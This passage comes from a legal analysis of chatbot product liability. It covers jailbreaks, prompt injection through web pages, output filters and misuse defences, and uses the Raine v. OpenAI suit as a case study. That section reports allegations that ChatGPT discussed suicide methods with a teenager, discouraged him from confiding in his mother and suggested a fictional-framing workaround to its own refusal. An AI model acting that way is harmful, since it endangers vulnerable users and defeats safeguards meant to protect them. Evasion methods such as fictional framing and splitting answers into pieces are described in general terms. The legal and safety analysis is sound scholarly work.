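Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect on two grounds besides failure to disclose evidence. The first is a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. The second is an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The European Law Institute points out that this second presumption depends on some understanding of what the product should never do. The invented company provided that understanding when it trained the chatbot to refuse the request. Even so, a court may hesitate to call the failure obvious if the user needed an elaborate trick to cause it. The victim of the prompt injection has a better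 claim to this presumption, because summarising a web page is a very ordinary use of a chatbot.

The presumption for technically complex cases, where the claimant need only show that a defect is likely, will probably matter more. Recital 48 lists machine learning as an example of complexity and does not require the claimant to explain how the AI system's workings make the defect hard to prove. An expert might show that a defect is likely by demonstrating that several simple variations of the jailbreak also worked, or that competing chatbots refused them all.

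California's rule is easier for claimants than the European one, because the burden of proof shifts to the defendant once the claimant has proved that the design caused the injury. The European rule also requires some evidence of a defect, and recital 48 of the Product Liability Directive describes it as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Both rules are better for claimants than section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, which would require them to make a full case for an alternative design.

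### What a claimant would propose instead

In a jailbreak case, the claimant's expert would probably first propose adding a filter that checks the chatbot's answers before the user sees them. Such a filter can work without any knowledge of the jailbreak method, because the recipe for the gas looks much the same however the user obtained it, and a program can learn to recognise it. So a safer design may have been available even if the method was unknown. The filter can still fail if the user gets the chatbot to write the answer in code or to deliver it in harmless-looking pieces.

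Monitoring across a whole conversation is meant to catch those pieces by checking what the user is assembling, rather than judging each message separately. Account bans work over a longer period. If the same subscriber had tried to get the gas instructions 30 times in a week, the claimant would ask why the account was still open. The most drastic proposal is to withhold the ability, either by removing dangerous material from the training data or by limiting access to customers whose identity the company has checked.

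Some safeguards are hard to describe as part of a product's design. Ramakrishnan argues that if employees review suspicious accounts badly, the complaint is about carelessness rather than a defect in the chatbot. Even an automatic monitor may fall outside product liability if it runs separately from the chatbot and the company never sold it to anyone. He thinks negligence suits these cases better because it lets a court consider testing, monitoring and release together. He also worries that a jury thinking about "design" will overlook poor testing, since developers discover much of a model's behaviour through training rather than choosing it.

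The last point is weaker for jailbreaks than for other failures, because a company chooses what its chatbot should refuse and how many filters to run, and those are design choices in the ordinary sense. But his objection is convincing for account bans that depend on human judgment, and a careful lawyer would also claim negligence. Mindy Duffourc argues, in the abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog, that traditional tests of defectiveness suit static products, whereas AI products behave. She instead proposes a new category of "risk management defects".

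The proposed safeguard must also have been able to prevent the injury. General Motors argued that the collision would have broken Soule's ankles regardless of the car's design, and the Supreme Court of California agreed that a manufacturer is not liable if a sound design would have led to the same injury. An AI company would argue that the new jailbreak would have bypassed the extra filter too.

The parties can test that claim much more directly than they could in 1984. A salvage dealer had thrown away the damaged floor of Soule's car, so the experts had to argue from photographs, crash tests and computer simulations. If the AI company has kept the conversation and the old version of the chatbot, an expert can rerun the conversation with the filter switched on. The expert would need to do this many times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The claimant would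 also have to show that the filter existed, or that the company could have built it, when the chatbot was on sale, so a filter trained afterwards on the same jailbreak would prove very little.

### What safeguards achieve and what they cost

Anthropic published unusually complete figures in its 2025 work on constitutional classifiers, filters trained on written rules about what to allow and block. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filters increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

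In January 2026, the company described a successor that evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation. A lightweight program screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a program that needs more computing power. Together they used about one-fortieth as much computing power as a simpler filter that also took context into account, and they refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

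These filters targeted information about weapons, so the figures may not carry over to household chemicals. A filter for cleaning products would receive far more innocent questions that look like dangerous ones. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5, whose new filter blocked more innocent requests than before.

The other measures have different drawbacks. Banning a user takes almost no computing, but a mistaken ban can cut a person off from a tool they use for work. Withholding an ability may take no computing at all, but it takes the ability away from everyone who had a good use for it.

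### One comparison in numbers

Suppose the invented chatbot handles a billion conversations a year, with annual computing costs of $50 million. Jailbreaks for poison gas cause five serious injuries a year, and a court values each injury at $2 million. The claimant says that an extra filter would have prevented four of the five. Each wrongful refusal wastes $2 worth of the user's time. The table compares a cheap filter with an expensive one. Both refusal rates and the 23.7% come from Anthropic's figures, and every other number is invented.

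| | Cheap filter | Expensive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented each year | 4, worth $8 million | 4, worth $8 million |
| Extra computing | 2%, or $1 million | 23.7%, or $11.9 million |
| Innocent requests refused | 0.05%, or 500,000, costing $1 million | 0.38%, or 3.8 million, costing $7.6 million |
| Total cost | $2 million | $19.5 million |

If the cheap filter was available, the chatbot without it fails the risk-utility test, because the company could have prevented $8 million of harm for $2 million, but if only the expensive filter was available, the chatbot passes. A safeguard that was too expensive to require in one year may be unreasonable to leave out two years later, so the outcome could depend on which date the court uses to judge the design.

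Wrongful refusals can also injure people. Suppose one in every 250,000 users whom the filter wrongly refuses was trying to find out which products not to mix, and is injured because they didn't get an answer. The cheap filter would then lead to two injuries and prevent four. Its total cost would rise to $6 million, which is still worth paying. The expensive filter would lead to about 15 injuries and prevent the same four. The court in *Barker* described a similar problem, in which moving a car's fuel tank might prevent one kind of explosion but create a greater risk in more common accidents.

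The figure of five injuries is the least certain. Nobody keeps a reliable count of people hurt after a jailbreak, and the developer would point out that a determined user can learn which products to avoid mixing from the labels on the bottles. If the chatbot added only one injury a year, the cheap filter would prevent $1.6 million of harm at a cost of $2 million, and the design without it would pass. In California, the developer would have to persuade the jury that the number was that low, while under section 2(b) the claimant would have to show that it was higher.

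Comparing designs prevents a developer from weighing five injuries against everything the chatbot does for its users, a comparison the developer would easily win. The version with the filter can also help with homework and letters, so those benefits don't favor either design. Only the help that the filter would block counts against adding the filter.

### "Every chatbot can be jailbroken"

The developer's best reply is that no safer design exists, since government testers have defeated the safeguards of every system they examined. The developer would argue that a chatbot isn't defective for failing to resist jailbreaks if nobody can build one that does.

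Few claimants would demand a perfect design, which is the demand this reply addresses. Section 2(b) requires a design that would have *reduced or avoided* the risk, and the factors in *Barker* refer to a safer alternative. A car is safer with seat belts even though they do not save everyone. Similarly, testers need much longer to break some models than others, which shows that some designs are safer even if testers eventually break them all.

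In court, evidence that a developer's safeguards were as good as anyone else's would be relevant but not conclusive, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. The Restatement's commentary on section 2(b) applies the same idea to products, so an expert can establish a reasonable alternative design even if no manufacturer has adopted it. Industry practice counts for even less under the consumer expectations test. In *Soule*, the court repeated its earlier statement that a product must meet the expectations of the public, "not the industry or a government agency".

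The loader's manufacturer had relied on industry practice too. Its expert testified that no competing loader of similar height had outriggers, but conceded that one competitor offered them as an option on a taller model. The Supreme Court of California did not rule on this argument, so *Barker* is not a precedent on custom. But the testimony shows how easily such a claim can be weakened. A developer that says nobody runs a second filter on questions about household chemicals will have trouble defending that claim if a single competitor does.

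Ramakrishnan looked for lawsuits in which a model had behaved dangerously against its developer's wishes and the developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, but he found none. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued it. He thinks a company that released a model while admitting it could not control the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Jailbreak cases differ somewhat because the developer can also blame the user, but the admission would sound just as bad to a jury.

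The reply is much stronger when the evidence shows that no filter then available would have stopped this jailbreak. The claimant must then argue that the company should have sold the chatbot without the dangerous ability, or not sold it at all. Negligence law can support that argument. In *Bolton v Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if playing there creates a substantial risk to others. The House of Lords nevertheless found for the club because the risk was very small.

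Withholding an ability is a more realistic proposal than withdrawing a whole chatbot, but the developer can argue that it would make the chatbot a different product. The loader's manufacturer made a similar point when its expert said that outriggers would simply have given the machine the functions of a crane. The strength of this argument depends on the ability. A consumer chatbot that cannot help design a virus is still recognisably the same product, and hardly any subscriber would notice the change. Instructions for making toxic gas from cleaning products are harder to remove, because a chatbot needs most of the same information to warn people which products not to mix.

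## Misuse by the person who is hurt

In one version of the hypothetical case, the subscriber tries the gas instructions at home and inhales the gas himself. The company can argue that he hurt himself after bypassing a refusal meant partly to protect him, an argument it can't make against the neighbour in the stairwell. Makers of cars, tyres and factory machines have made similar arguments for decades, and American courts mostly respond by asking whether the maker should have expected the misuse.

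### From intended use to foreseeable use

Roy Evans died when another vehicle hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon and the side collapsed. His family blamed the design of the frame, but in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the claim. It held that a car need only be fit for its intended purpose, which "does not include its participation in collisions with other objects". The judges accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions, but thought this made no difference. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana quoted the court's description of a car's intended purpose in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1976).

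The federal appeals court in St Louis disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). A head-on crash had driven the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into the driver's head. The court held that because crashes are an inevitable part of driving, a carmaker must take reasonable care to protect people in them, though it agreed with General Motors that nobody can build an accident-proof car. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later described this as a duty "to eliminate any unreasonable risk of foreseeable injury" in a collision, even one the maker did nothing to cause. Other courts followed one decision or the other until the Chicago court overruled *Evans* in 1977.

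A developer that says it never meant its chatbot to explain poison gas is making the argument from *Evans*, which is unlikely to succeed in American courts. *Larsen* does help the developer somewhat, because under it the maker pays only for the additional injury that a better design would have prevented. If the subscriber would have found the same instructions elsewhere that evening, the chatbot's weak refusal may have caused no additional injury.

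### The speeding driver and the woman in the boot

Unlike most crashes, a jailbreak is deliberate. But so is speeding, and a case about a tyre shows how broadly a court can interpret foreseeability. In January 1976, Shelby Leleux bought a Mercury Cougar with a 425-horsepower engine and tyres that Goodyear had designed and tested for speeds up to about 85 miles an hour. One morning that June, after a night of drinking, he drove it along a Louisiana back road at more than 100. After about six minutes, the tread came off a rear tyre. Leleux died and his passenger was seriously injured.

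Ford argued that this was misuse, outside the "normal use" for which Louisiana law made it responsible. The federal appeals court rejected the argument in *Lebouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980). Judge Reavley wrote that "normal use" is a legal term covering every reasonably foreseeable use, and that such speeds were "to be readily expected" of a powerful car marketed to young drivers. Neither the illegality of speeding nor Leleux's own carelessness barred the claim, and the trial judge had found that his drunkenness did not contribute to the accident.

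Ford also argued that the danger was obvious, especially to a man who raced stock cars as a hobby. Reavley replied that every driver knows the general dangers of speed, but Leleux had no reason to know that the tread would separate. The owner's manual said that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but not whether the car had them. The court held Ford liable for fitting these tyres without an adequate warning, and did not find the tyre itself defective.

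The subscriber could use that distinction. He knew the gas was poisonous, but he may not have known how little of it would hurt him, or that the chatbot's instructions left out an important step. A developer would answer that the refusal was a much clearer warning than Ford's manual, since it appeared on the screen when he asked.

Other courts have been harder on reckless users. In 1967, the federal appeals court in Chicago held in *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* that a carmaker need not guard against "grossly careless misuse of his product by reckless drivers". The decision relied on *Evans*, so it now carries less weight. Louisiana later replaced its "normal use" test with "reasonably anticipated use". The Fifth Circuit said the old test, unlike the new one, had included foreseeable misuse contrary to the maker's instructions.

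The most useful American case for developers is *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co., Inc* (1984). In 1980, Connie Daniell shut herself in the boot of a Ford LTD, intending to die. She got out after nine days and sued Ford because the boot had no release on the inside. Judge Baldock of the federal court in New Mexico decided the case for Ford without a trial. He called her use of the boot "an unforeseeable use as a matter of law", so Ford had no duty to design a release. Ford also had no duty to warn her, because the danger was obvious and a warning would probably not have stopped her.

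People in the car industry seem to retell the case with the wrong outcome. In *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*, Castaing describes a woman who spent nine days in her car's boot after a suicide attempt, and reports that a jury found for her.

Baldock reached his result by describing the use narrowly. He stressed that nobody had become trapped by accident. Whether somebody might end up inside a closed boot would have been a less clear question, since children climb into boots. After children died that way, the US government required an inside release in new cars from 2001. A release would have helped Daniell whatever her reasons for being there. In a jailbreak case, the developer will similarly say that nobody could have foreseen this man using this trick for this purpose, and the claimant will reply that people try to talk chatbots out of refusals every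 day.

The boot's design also mattered to the judge, because its dimensions, its high sill and the effort of closing the lid from inside all discouraged an adult from getting in. A chatbot's text box, by contrast, accepts anything the user types, and the product's main selling point is that it responds.

### Removed safety guards

Developers may prefer to compare a jailbreak with the removal of a safety guard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old was operating a plastic-moulding machine with a gate that kept hands away from the moving parts. His employer had cut a hole in the gate so that strings of beads could pass through, and the boy's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the maker was not responsible for a substantial alteration that destroyed a key safety feature after the sale, even if the maker could have foreseen it. There was evidence that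 this maker had known about the employer's practice.

The same court qualified that rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). Another 17-year-old had lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer removed the guard. Hobart had sold the grinder with the guard attached but no warning against using the machine without it. It later learned that many customers were removing their guards, and began putting warnings on new machines. The court held that a maker can be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable alteration even where *Robinson* rules out a design claim. A warning costs much less than a guard that nobody can remove. The jury put 5% of the blame on Hobart and 95% on the shop, and a second jury later assigned a third of the responsibility to the boy.

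Under *Robinson*, foreseeability is irrelevant to the design claim. If typing a jailbreak counts as removing a guard, a developer in New York could admit that it expected jailbreaks and still defeat that claim.

The moulding machine seems a poor comparison for a hosted chatbot, however. The employer altered a machine that had been safe when it left the factory, but a subscriber who types a clever prompt doesn't alter the model, and the next subscriber gets it with the same weakness. The machine had also left its maker's hands, while the chatbot still runs on the company's servers, where the company can read the attempt as it happens. And the gate was meant to stop a hand from slipping, not to withstand deliberate tampering by the employer, whereas a refusal is meant to resist people who want the answer.

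A child-resistant medicine cap is a better physical comparison. American regulators test these caps by giving them to groups of small children, showing the children how to open them, and counting how many still fail. Under the law, a cap must resist deliberate attempts to open it, but it can pass even if some children succeed.

The comparison with guards works much better for models that people can download. Someone with modest technical skill can retrain such a model to stop refusing requests altogether. That is a physical alteration in every sense that mattered in *Robinson*, and the developer can't undo it. Under *Liriano*, the developer might still have to warn people about what the altered model can do, though the person who altered it would learn little from a warning.

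A subscriber who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot is probably most like the speeding driver. He uses the product as the company built it, but goes past a limit that the company set and knows people will try to exceed. That he did so on purpose matters more to how much compensation he deserves than to how good the chatbot's refusal should have been.

### Sharing the blame

Most American states deal with that question through comparative fault. In 1978, the Supreme Court of California decided in *Daly v. General Motors* that juries may reduce compensation by the injured person's share of the blame in strict liability cases too. If the subscriber's injuries are worth $1 million and a jury finds him 80% responsible, he receives $200,000. In many other states he would receive nothing, because his share is more than half.

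California also lets a maker escape liability entirely if it proves that misuse was the sole cause of the harm. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the misuse must be so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A jailbreak against a chatbot that its maker trained to resist jailbreaks would rarely meet that standard. The company would do better to concede that the misuse was foreseeable and argue about how much of the fault was the user's. It could expect to do well with that argument against an adult who ignored a clear refusal.

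The victim of the prompt injection did not misuse anything, since he only asked for a summary. The company could argue that he should have checked advice about chemicals before following it, but failing to check is ordinary carelessness and probably accounts for a small share of the blame.

### What the Raine family alleges

The leading American dispute over these ideas began on 26 August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam. They allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, and violations of California's law on unfair business practices. None of the following allegations has been tested at trial.

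Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT became his closest confidant within months, and he told it about his anxiety and later his thoughts of suicide. The complaint alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT discussed methods with him, sometimes giving him details of crisis services before continuing. It also alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

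The parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected much of this but did not end the conversations. Automated checks flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and the chatbot's memory recorded that he was 16. The last photograph he uploaded scored 0% for risk, though the parents say it plainly showed what he intended.

Most of the exchanges quoted in the complaint describe safeguards failing without a jailbreak. But in one exchange in March 2025, ChatGPT offered to help if Adam was asking for "a writing or world-building angle". When he asked for something more specific, it first resisted and gave him crisis resources, then answered after he said he was building a character. This was a jailbreak by fictional framing, one of the oldest known methods, and his parents say ChatGPT had taught it to him.

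Adam's family anticipated the misuse defence in their complaint, which calls his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices, including a memory for intimate details, a habit of agreeing with the user, and a manner that imitated human sympathy. In October 2025 they amended it to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before he died.

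### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that to the extent that the death had any "cause", Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" had caused or contributed to it (quoted by Futurism). Defence lawyers plead everything they can at this stage, so the list does not show which item OpenAI would rely on at trial. "Unauthorized" and "unforeseeable" also fit badly together, because a company that has written a rule against a use has plainly foreseen it.

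OpenAI also said in its answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It added that Adam had told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. OpenAI said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

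The hundred referrals help OpenAI on negligence, because they show that a safeguard existed and often worked. They may also help on causation, as may a message in the complaint in which Adam said his suicidal thoughts began when he was about 11. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which nobody else is liable, though they have made exceptions where a defendant's wrongdoing caused the state of mind that led to it. The referrals do not help on foreseeability, because they show that OpenAI expected signs of suicidal intent when it built the system.

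OpenAI's own statistics also suggest that such use was foreseeable. In October 2025, a month before it pleaded unforeseeable use, the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had trained its models to respond to such users well before Adam died, although it could say that it did not have this estimate while he was alive.

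On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had also conceded in a blog post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. OpenAI said it had learned this over time, but not when. If its engineers knew before April 2025, that would be strong evidence for the family, because Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by that March. If they learned it only afterwards, the concession mostly shows that longer tests would have revealed the weakness.

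Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer disturbing. He objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot the way the company had programmed it to work.

### An unforeseeable use is not an undiscoverable defect

OpenAI's misuse defence concerns what Adam did with ChatGPT, not whether anyone could have discovered that the safeguards were weak. Such a defence is most useful to a maker that cannot deny knowing about the weakness. In the tyre case, Goodyear had run tyres of this type at 95 to 100 miles an hour for half an hour at a time, and about 10% had failed. Ford knew that the car could go faster than its tyres could safely handle. Neither company could have claimed that the weakness was undiscoverable, so Ford argued about the driver's conduct. In Daniell's case, Ford won even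 though anyone who looked inside the boot could have seen that it had no release.

Conversely, a company may fully expect people to try to get around its model's refusals and still have no way to find a particular method before release. Evidence about tests and published research would be needed to show whether the company could have found the method, while the foreseeability of the use depends on what users do, what they complain about and what the company's own policies forbid. A claimant's lawyer should therefore ask for both kinds of record.

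### Terms of use as a defence

OpenAI relied on its terms of use as well as on Adam's behaviour. The terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. They also prohibited bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards and using it for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* put the ban on suicide and self-harm use in its headline. Under another clause, people used the service at their own risk and OpenAI's liability was limited.

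Such terms are a weak contractual defense. Under the third Restatement, a disclaimer or waiver does not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for injury to a person. If a court decided that ChatGPT is a service, that rule would not help the Raines, and a waiver might carry more weight against an adult. But in California a minor can cancel most contracts, and if the minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. Adam's parents are also suing for their own loss, and they had not agreed to any terms for his account.

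The terms might work better as a warning, but a sentence in a long document that few people read is a weak one, and it does nothing for a user who is no longer thinking about consequences. *Lebouef* suggests that general cautions count for little unless they describe the specific danger. A ban on self-harm does not warn parents that the safeguards may weaken after a few hours of conversation.

Terms of use help the developer somewhat on comparative fault, because an adult who breaks a clear rule looks more blameworthy than one who was given no rule. But the same rule counts against the developer on foreseeability.

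### Where the case stands

In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' suit with 11 others against OpenAI. OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. The order, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also stopped further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines, who had filed months before most of the other plaintiffs and wanted an early trial, now had to wait for them.

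In July, lawyers for the claimants expected the number of suits to double to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. There was no reported ruling on the misuse defence.

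### The European wording

Under the EU's 2024 Directive, a product's reasonably foreseeable use is also relevant to whether the product is defective. Recital 31 extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of groups such as children.

Both of those examples describe people who fail to take care, so they do not easily cover an adult who deliberately bypasses a safeguard. The developer can argue that rewording a request 20 times after a clear refusal is unreasonable in any circumstances. The claimant's best reply is that the circumstances include the product. Rephrasing is a fairly normal way to use a chatbot that discusses almost anything, often refuses harmless questions by mistake, and sometimes complies when the user rephrases. This reply is convincing if the user added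 a line of context, but much less so if they pasted in a page of code designed to defeat its safeguards.

Recital 46 gives another definition when it explains when a court may presume a defect from an obvious malfunction. It covers the use the maker intended, the ordinary use that follows from the product's design, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Jailbreaking is predictable, but whether it is lawful depends on its purpose. Breaking a company's terms is a breach of contract but usually not a crime, and harming oneself is generally not a crime either. A court could decide that "lawful" excludes only behaviour that public law forbids. The definition might then cover the subscriber who experiments at home, unless making the gas was itself an offence. The speeding driver in Louisiana would have had more difficulty under this wording than he did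 under American law.

Even if the use was foreseeable and the chatbot defective, Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or remove the developer's liability where the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. National law determines what counts as fault and how to divide responsibility. The preamble gives the example of a person who carelessly fails to install a safety update. Deliberately defeating a safeguard is a more serious fault, so courts would probably cut the subscriber's compensation sharply, and some might award him nothing.

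Under Article 15 of the Directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude the developer's liability to the injured person. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 contains a similar ban. Recital 31 of the Directive adds that warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. A European developer may still show a court its terms as evidence that the user knew the rules, but a clause saying that people use the service at their own risk has no effect on a product liability claim.

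### Age and vulnerability

The user's age matters more than the wording of any single rule. Recital 31 mentions children, so a developer whose chatbot attracts teenagers must expect them to test its limits, lie about their purpose and ignore its terms. The developer of a chatbot that students use for homework can hardly deny this. The developer might reply that a 16-year-old is not like a young child who puts batteries in their mouth. That argument is reasonable for teenagers who write jailbreaks for fun, but weak when the risk comes from distress, to which teenagers are especially prone.

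Younger users also bear less of the blame. California law compares a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful young person of the same age, intelligence and experience. In Germany, a child under seven cannot legally be at fault, and the responsibility of anyone from seven to 17 depends on whether they could understand what they were doing. Judges and juries will probably also be reluctant to assign much fault to a suicidal boy, particularly if they believe the product made his condition worse.

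Courts make less allowance for adults than for children. American negligence law has usually held mentally ill adults to the ordinary standard when they injure others, though courts have often been more lenient when judging their share of fault for their own injuries. Recital 31 mentions children only as an example, so European courts could treat people in a mental health crisis as another group whose behaviour the maker should foresee. Whether a developer can recognise such a user is a factual question. A chatbot company may have months of messages in which the user describes the crisis, whereas a carmaker never learns who has climbed into the boot of a car it sold.

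## Harm to others when a user or outsider defeats the safeguards

The neighbour injured by the gas in the stairwell never used the chatbot, so the company can't accuse her of misusing it. It will blame the subscriber, who jailbroke the chatbot, mixed the products and released the gas. Under American law, it would argue that his crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the company of responsibility even though the chatbot's weak safeguards contributed to the injury. The company could make much the same argument about the outsider who hid a command in a web page.

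### When a later crime excuses the company

The test varies by state. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), a suit over the Oklahoma City bombing, Judge Russell applied Oklahoma's version. Under it, a later act excuses the defendant if the act was independent of what the defendant did, it was enough in itself to cause the harm, and the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it. Courts are more willing to call an act independent if it is a crime, and an act can be enough in itself even if the defendant's product made it easier. The subscriber's attack probably meets the first two conditions, so the remaining question is whether the developer could reasonably have foreseen it.

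Section 449 of the second Restatement limits the defence. If a defendant was negligent because someone was likely to act in a particular way, the defendant remains liable when someone does, even if the act is a crime. For example, a locksmith who carelessly fits a lock that any key will open can't avoid liability by arguing that the burglar chose to steal.

Two cases about stolen chemicals show how the rule can lead to different results. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), teenagers who worked at a high school stole chemicals from it and left them in some bushes, where an eight-year-old found them and was burned. New York's highest court upheld the verdict for the boy because students taking the chemicals was exactly what the school should have guarded against. In *Henry v. Merck*, which Russell followed, a worker stole acid from a chemical plant and used it to attack another woman. The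 plant's owner was not liable because the worker had been a model employee and nothing suggested that she would steal acid to use as a weapon.

A refusal to explain how to make poison gas is much more like the school's duty to lock up its chemicals. The refusal's only purpose is to keep the instructions from people who might hurt themselves or others with them. If a jury finds that the refusal was carelessly weak, it will be because people were likely to get around it, so the company can hardly claim to be surprised that the subscriber did.

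Liability under section 449 depends on how likely the misuse was, and people are at least as likely to misuse a chatbot that refuses nothing. This answers the objection a developer might raise, that it is being punished for trying to prevent misuse because a chatbot with no refusals would have no safeguard to defeat.

The developer has another way to avoid liability, because the rule applies only to a negligent defendant. Americans generally have no duty to prevent crimes by strangers. The main exceptions are for people whose own acts have exposed somebody to a high risk, and for relationships such as innkeeper and guest. The neighbour has no relationship with the company, so she would have to argue under the first exception that the company created the risk by selling a chatbot that could supply the instructions. In the leading cases that favour manufacturers, the judges relied on the absence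 of a duty at least as much as on causation.

### The fertiliser bombs

On 26 February 1993, terrorists set off a bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued the companies that had allegedly made two of the bomb's ingredients, the fertilisers ammonium nitrate and urea. On the facts in its complaint, the companies could hardly have argued that the danger was undiscoverable. A 1968 patent covered a way to stop ammonium nitrate from detonating by mixing in 5 to 10% of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. One stated purpose was to deter bombers, and from 1985 any manufacturer could use the process free of charge. Britain and Ireland had required less explosive fertilisers since the early 1970s.

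The manufacturers won without a trial. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, in an opinion by Judge Roth, assumed that the allegations were true and still found no duty. The fertiliser could not explode until the bombers mixed it with other substances, the makers had no control over it after the sale, and a bomb had nothing to do with its purpose. The court also held that the bombing was not "objectively foreseeable". It thought that one accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad made such an attack only a remote possibility. It also treated the terrorists' acts as a superseding cause.

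This precedent is very useful to developers because the makers won even though a cheap, safer design allegedly existed. The court also gave no weight to what the makers knew about earlier bombs. New Jersey's test is what the industry's general experience would have led a reasonable manufacturer to expect. A developer would still gain little by arguing that its own published warnings about jailbreaks are equally irrelevant. The UK government's testers have publicly reported jailbreaks for every system they examined, so jailbreaks are the industry's general experience.

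The Oklahoma City victims lost for similar reasons. They alleged that ICI had sold an explosive grade of ammonium nitrate mislabelled as fertiliser. They said a speaker at an industry meeting in the early 1970s had pointed out that somebody could drive a 20-ton lorry load of it into a town. Judge Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen criminals somewhere in the United States using its product in a bomb. But he held that this was not the kind of foreseeability the law required, because the typical buyer was a farmer and the bombers had used a false name to buy the product from a farm cooperative in Kansas. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed in 1998.

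As in the infected blood case, it matters how broadly a court describes the danger, but the American judges chose the narrow description. On their approach, the invented company would argue that it could foresee jailbreaks but not a gas attack in a block of flats. Although jailbreaks happen every day, attacks that result from them are rare, and the claimant would struggle to show that they are any more common than fertiliser bombs were.

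Still, the comparison is too favourable to the developer. The fertiliser is more like the cleaning products, which are also harmless until somebody combines them, and the neighbour isn't suing their makers. The chatbot supplied the recipe from the company's own servers, where the company could have checked the answer before it went out, whereas the fertiliser makers had no part in what happened after the sale. The company had also built the refusal to stop this very request, while buyers don't choose fertiliser for its resistance to terrorist use.

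Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result in the New York case but thought that both fertiliser decisions rested "largely on a slender and temporal reed", namely that nobody could have foreseen the attacks. He suggested that experience and a failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties. He was right about New Jersey law, which depended on what makers could expect in February 1993. But he overlooked part of Roth's reasoning on New York law, under which the makers owed no duty to prevent criminals from altering the fertiliser, however foreseeable the alteration was. Publicity about jailbreaks would therefore weaken a developer's position much more in New Jersey than in New York.

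### Poisoned Tylenol

One of the New York cases that Roth relied on arose from a poisoning. In 1982, somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in the Chicago area, killing several people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then required packaging that would show signs of tampering. Tylenol's manufacturer, McNeil, used three barriers: a foil seal, a plastic seal round the cap and a box glued shut. In February 1986, Diane Elsroth took two Tylenol capsules for a headache and died. A poisoner had apparently opened a package, resealed it so well that nobody noticed, and put it back on a shop shelf.

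In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), the manufacturer knew from its own research that a skilled criminal could get past the seals on its packaging without leaving a trace that customers would see. The federal court in Manhattan still ruled for the company without a trial. Judge Goettel held that a drug maker has no duty to design its products to frustrate criminal tampering. He considered the packaging reasonable even if such a duty existed, since the FDA had concluded that "tamper-proof packaging is not possible" and the claimant had offered no evidence of a better feasible version.

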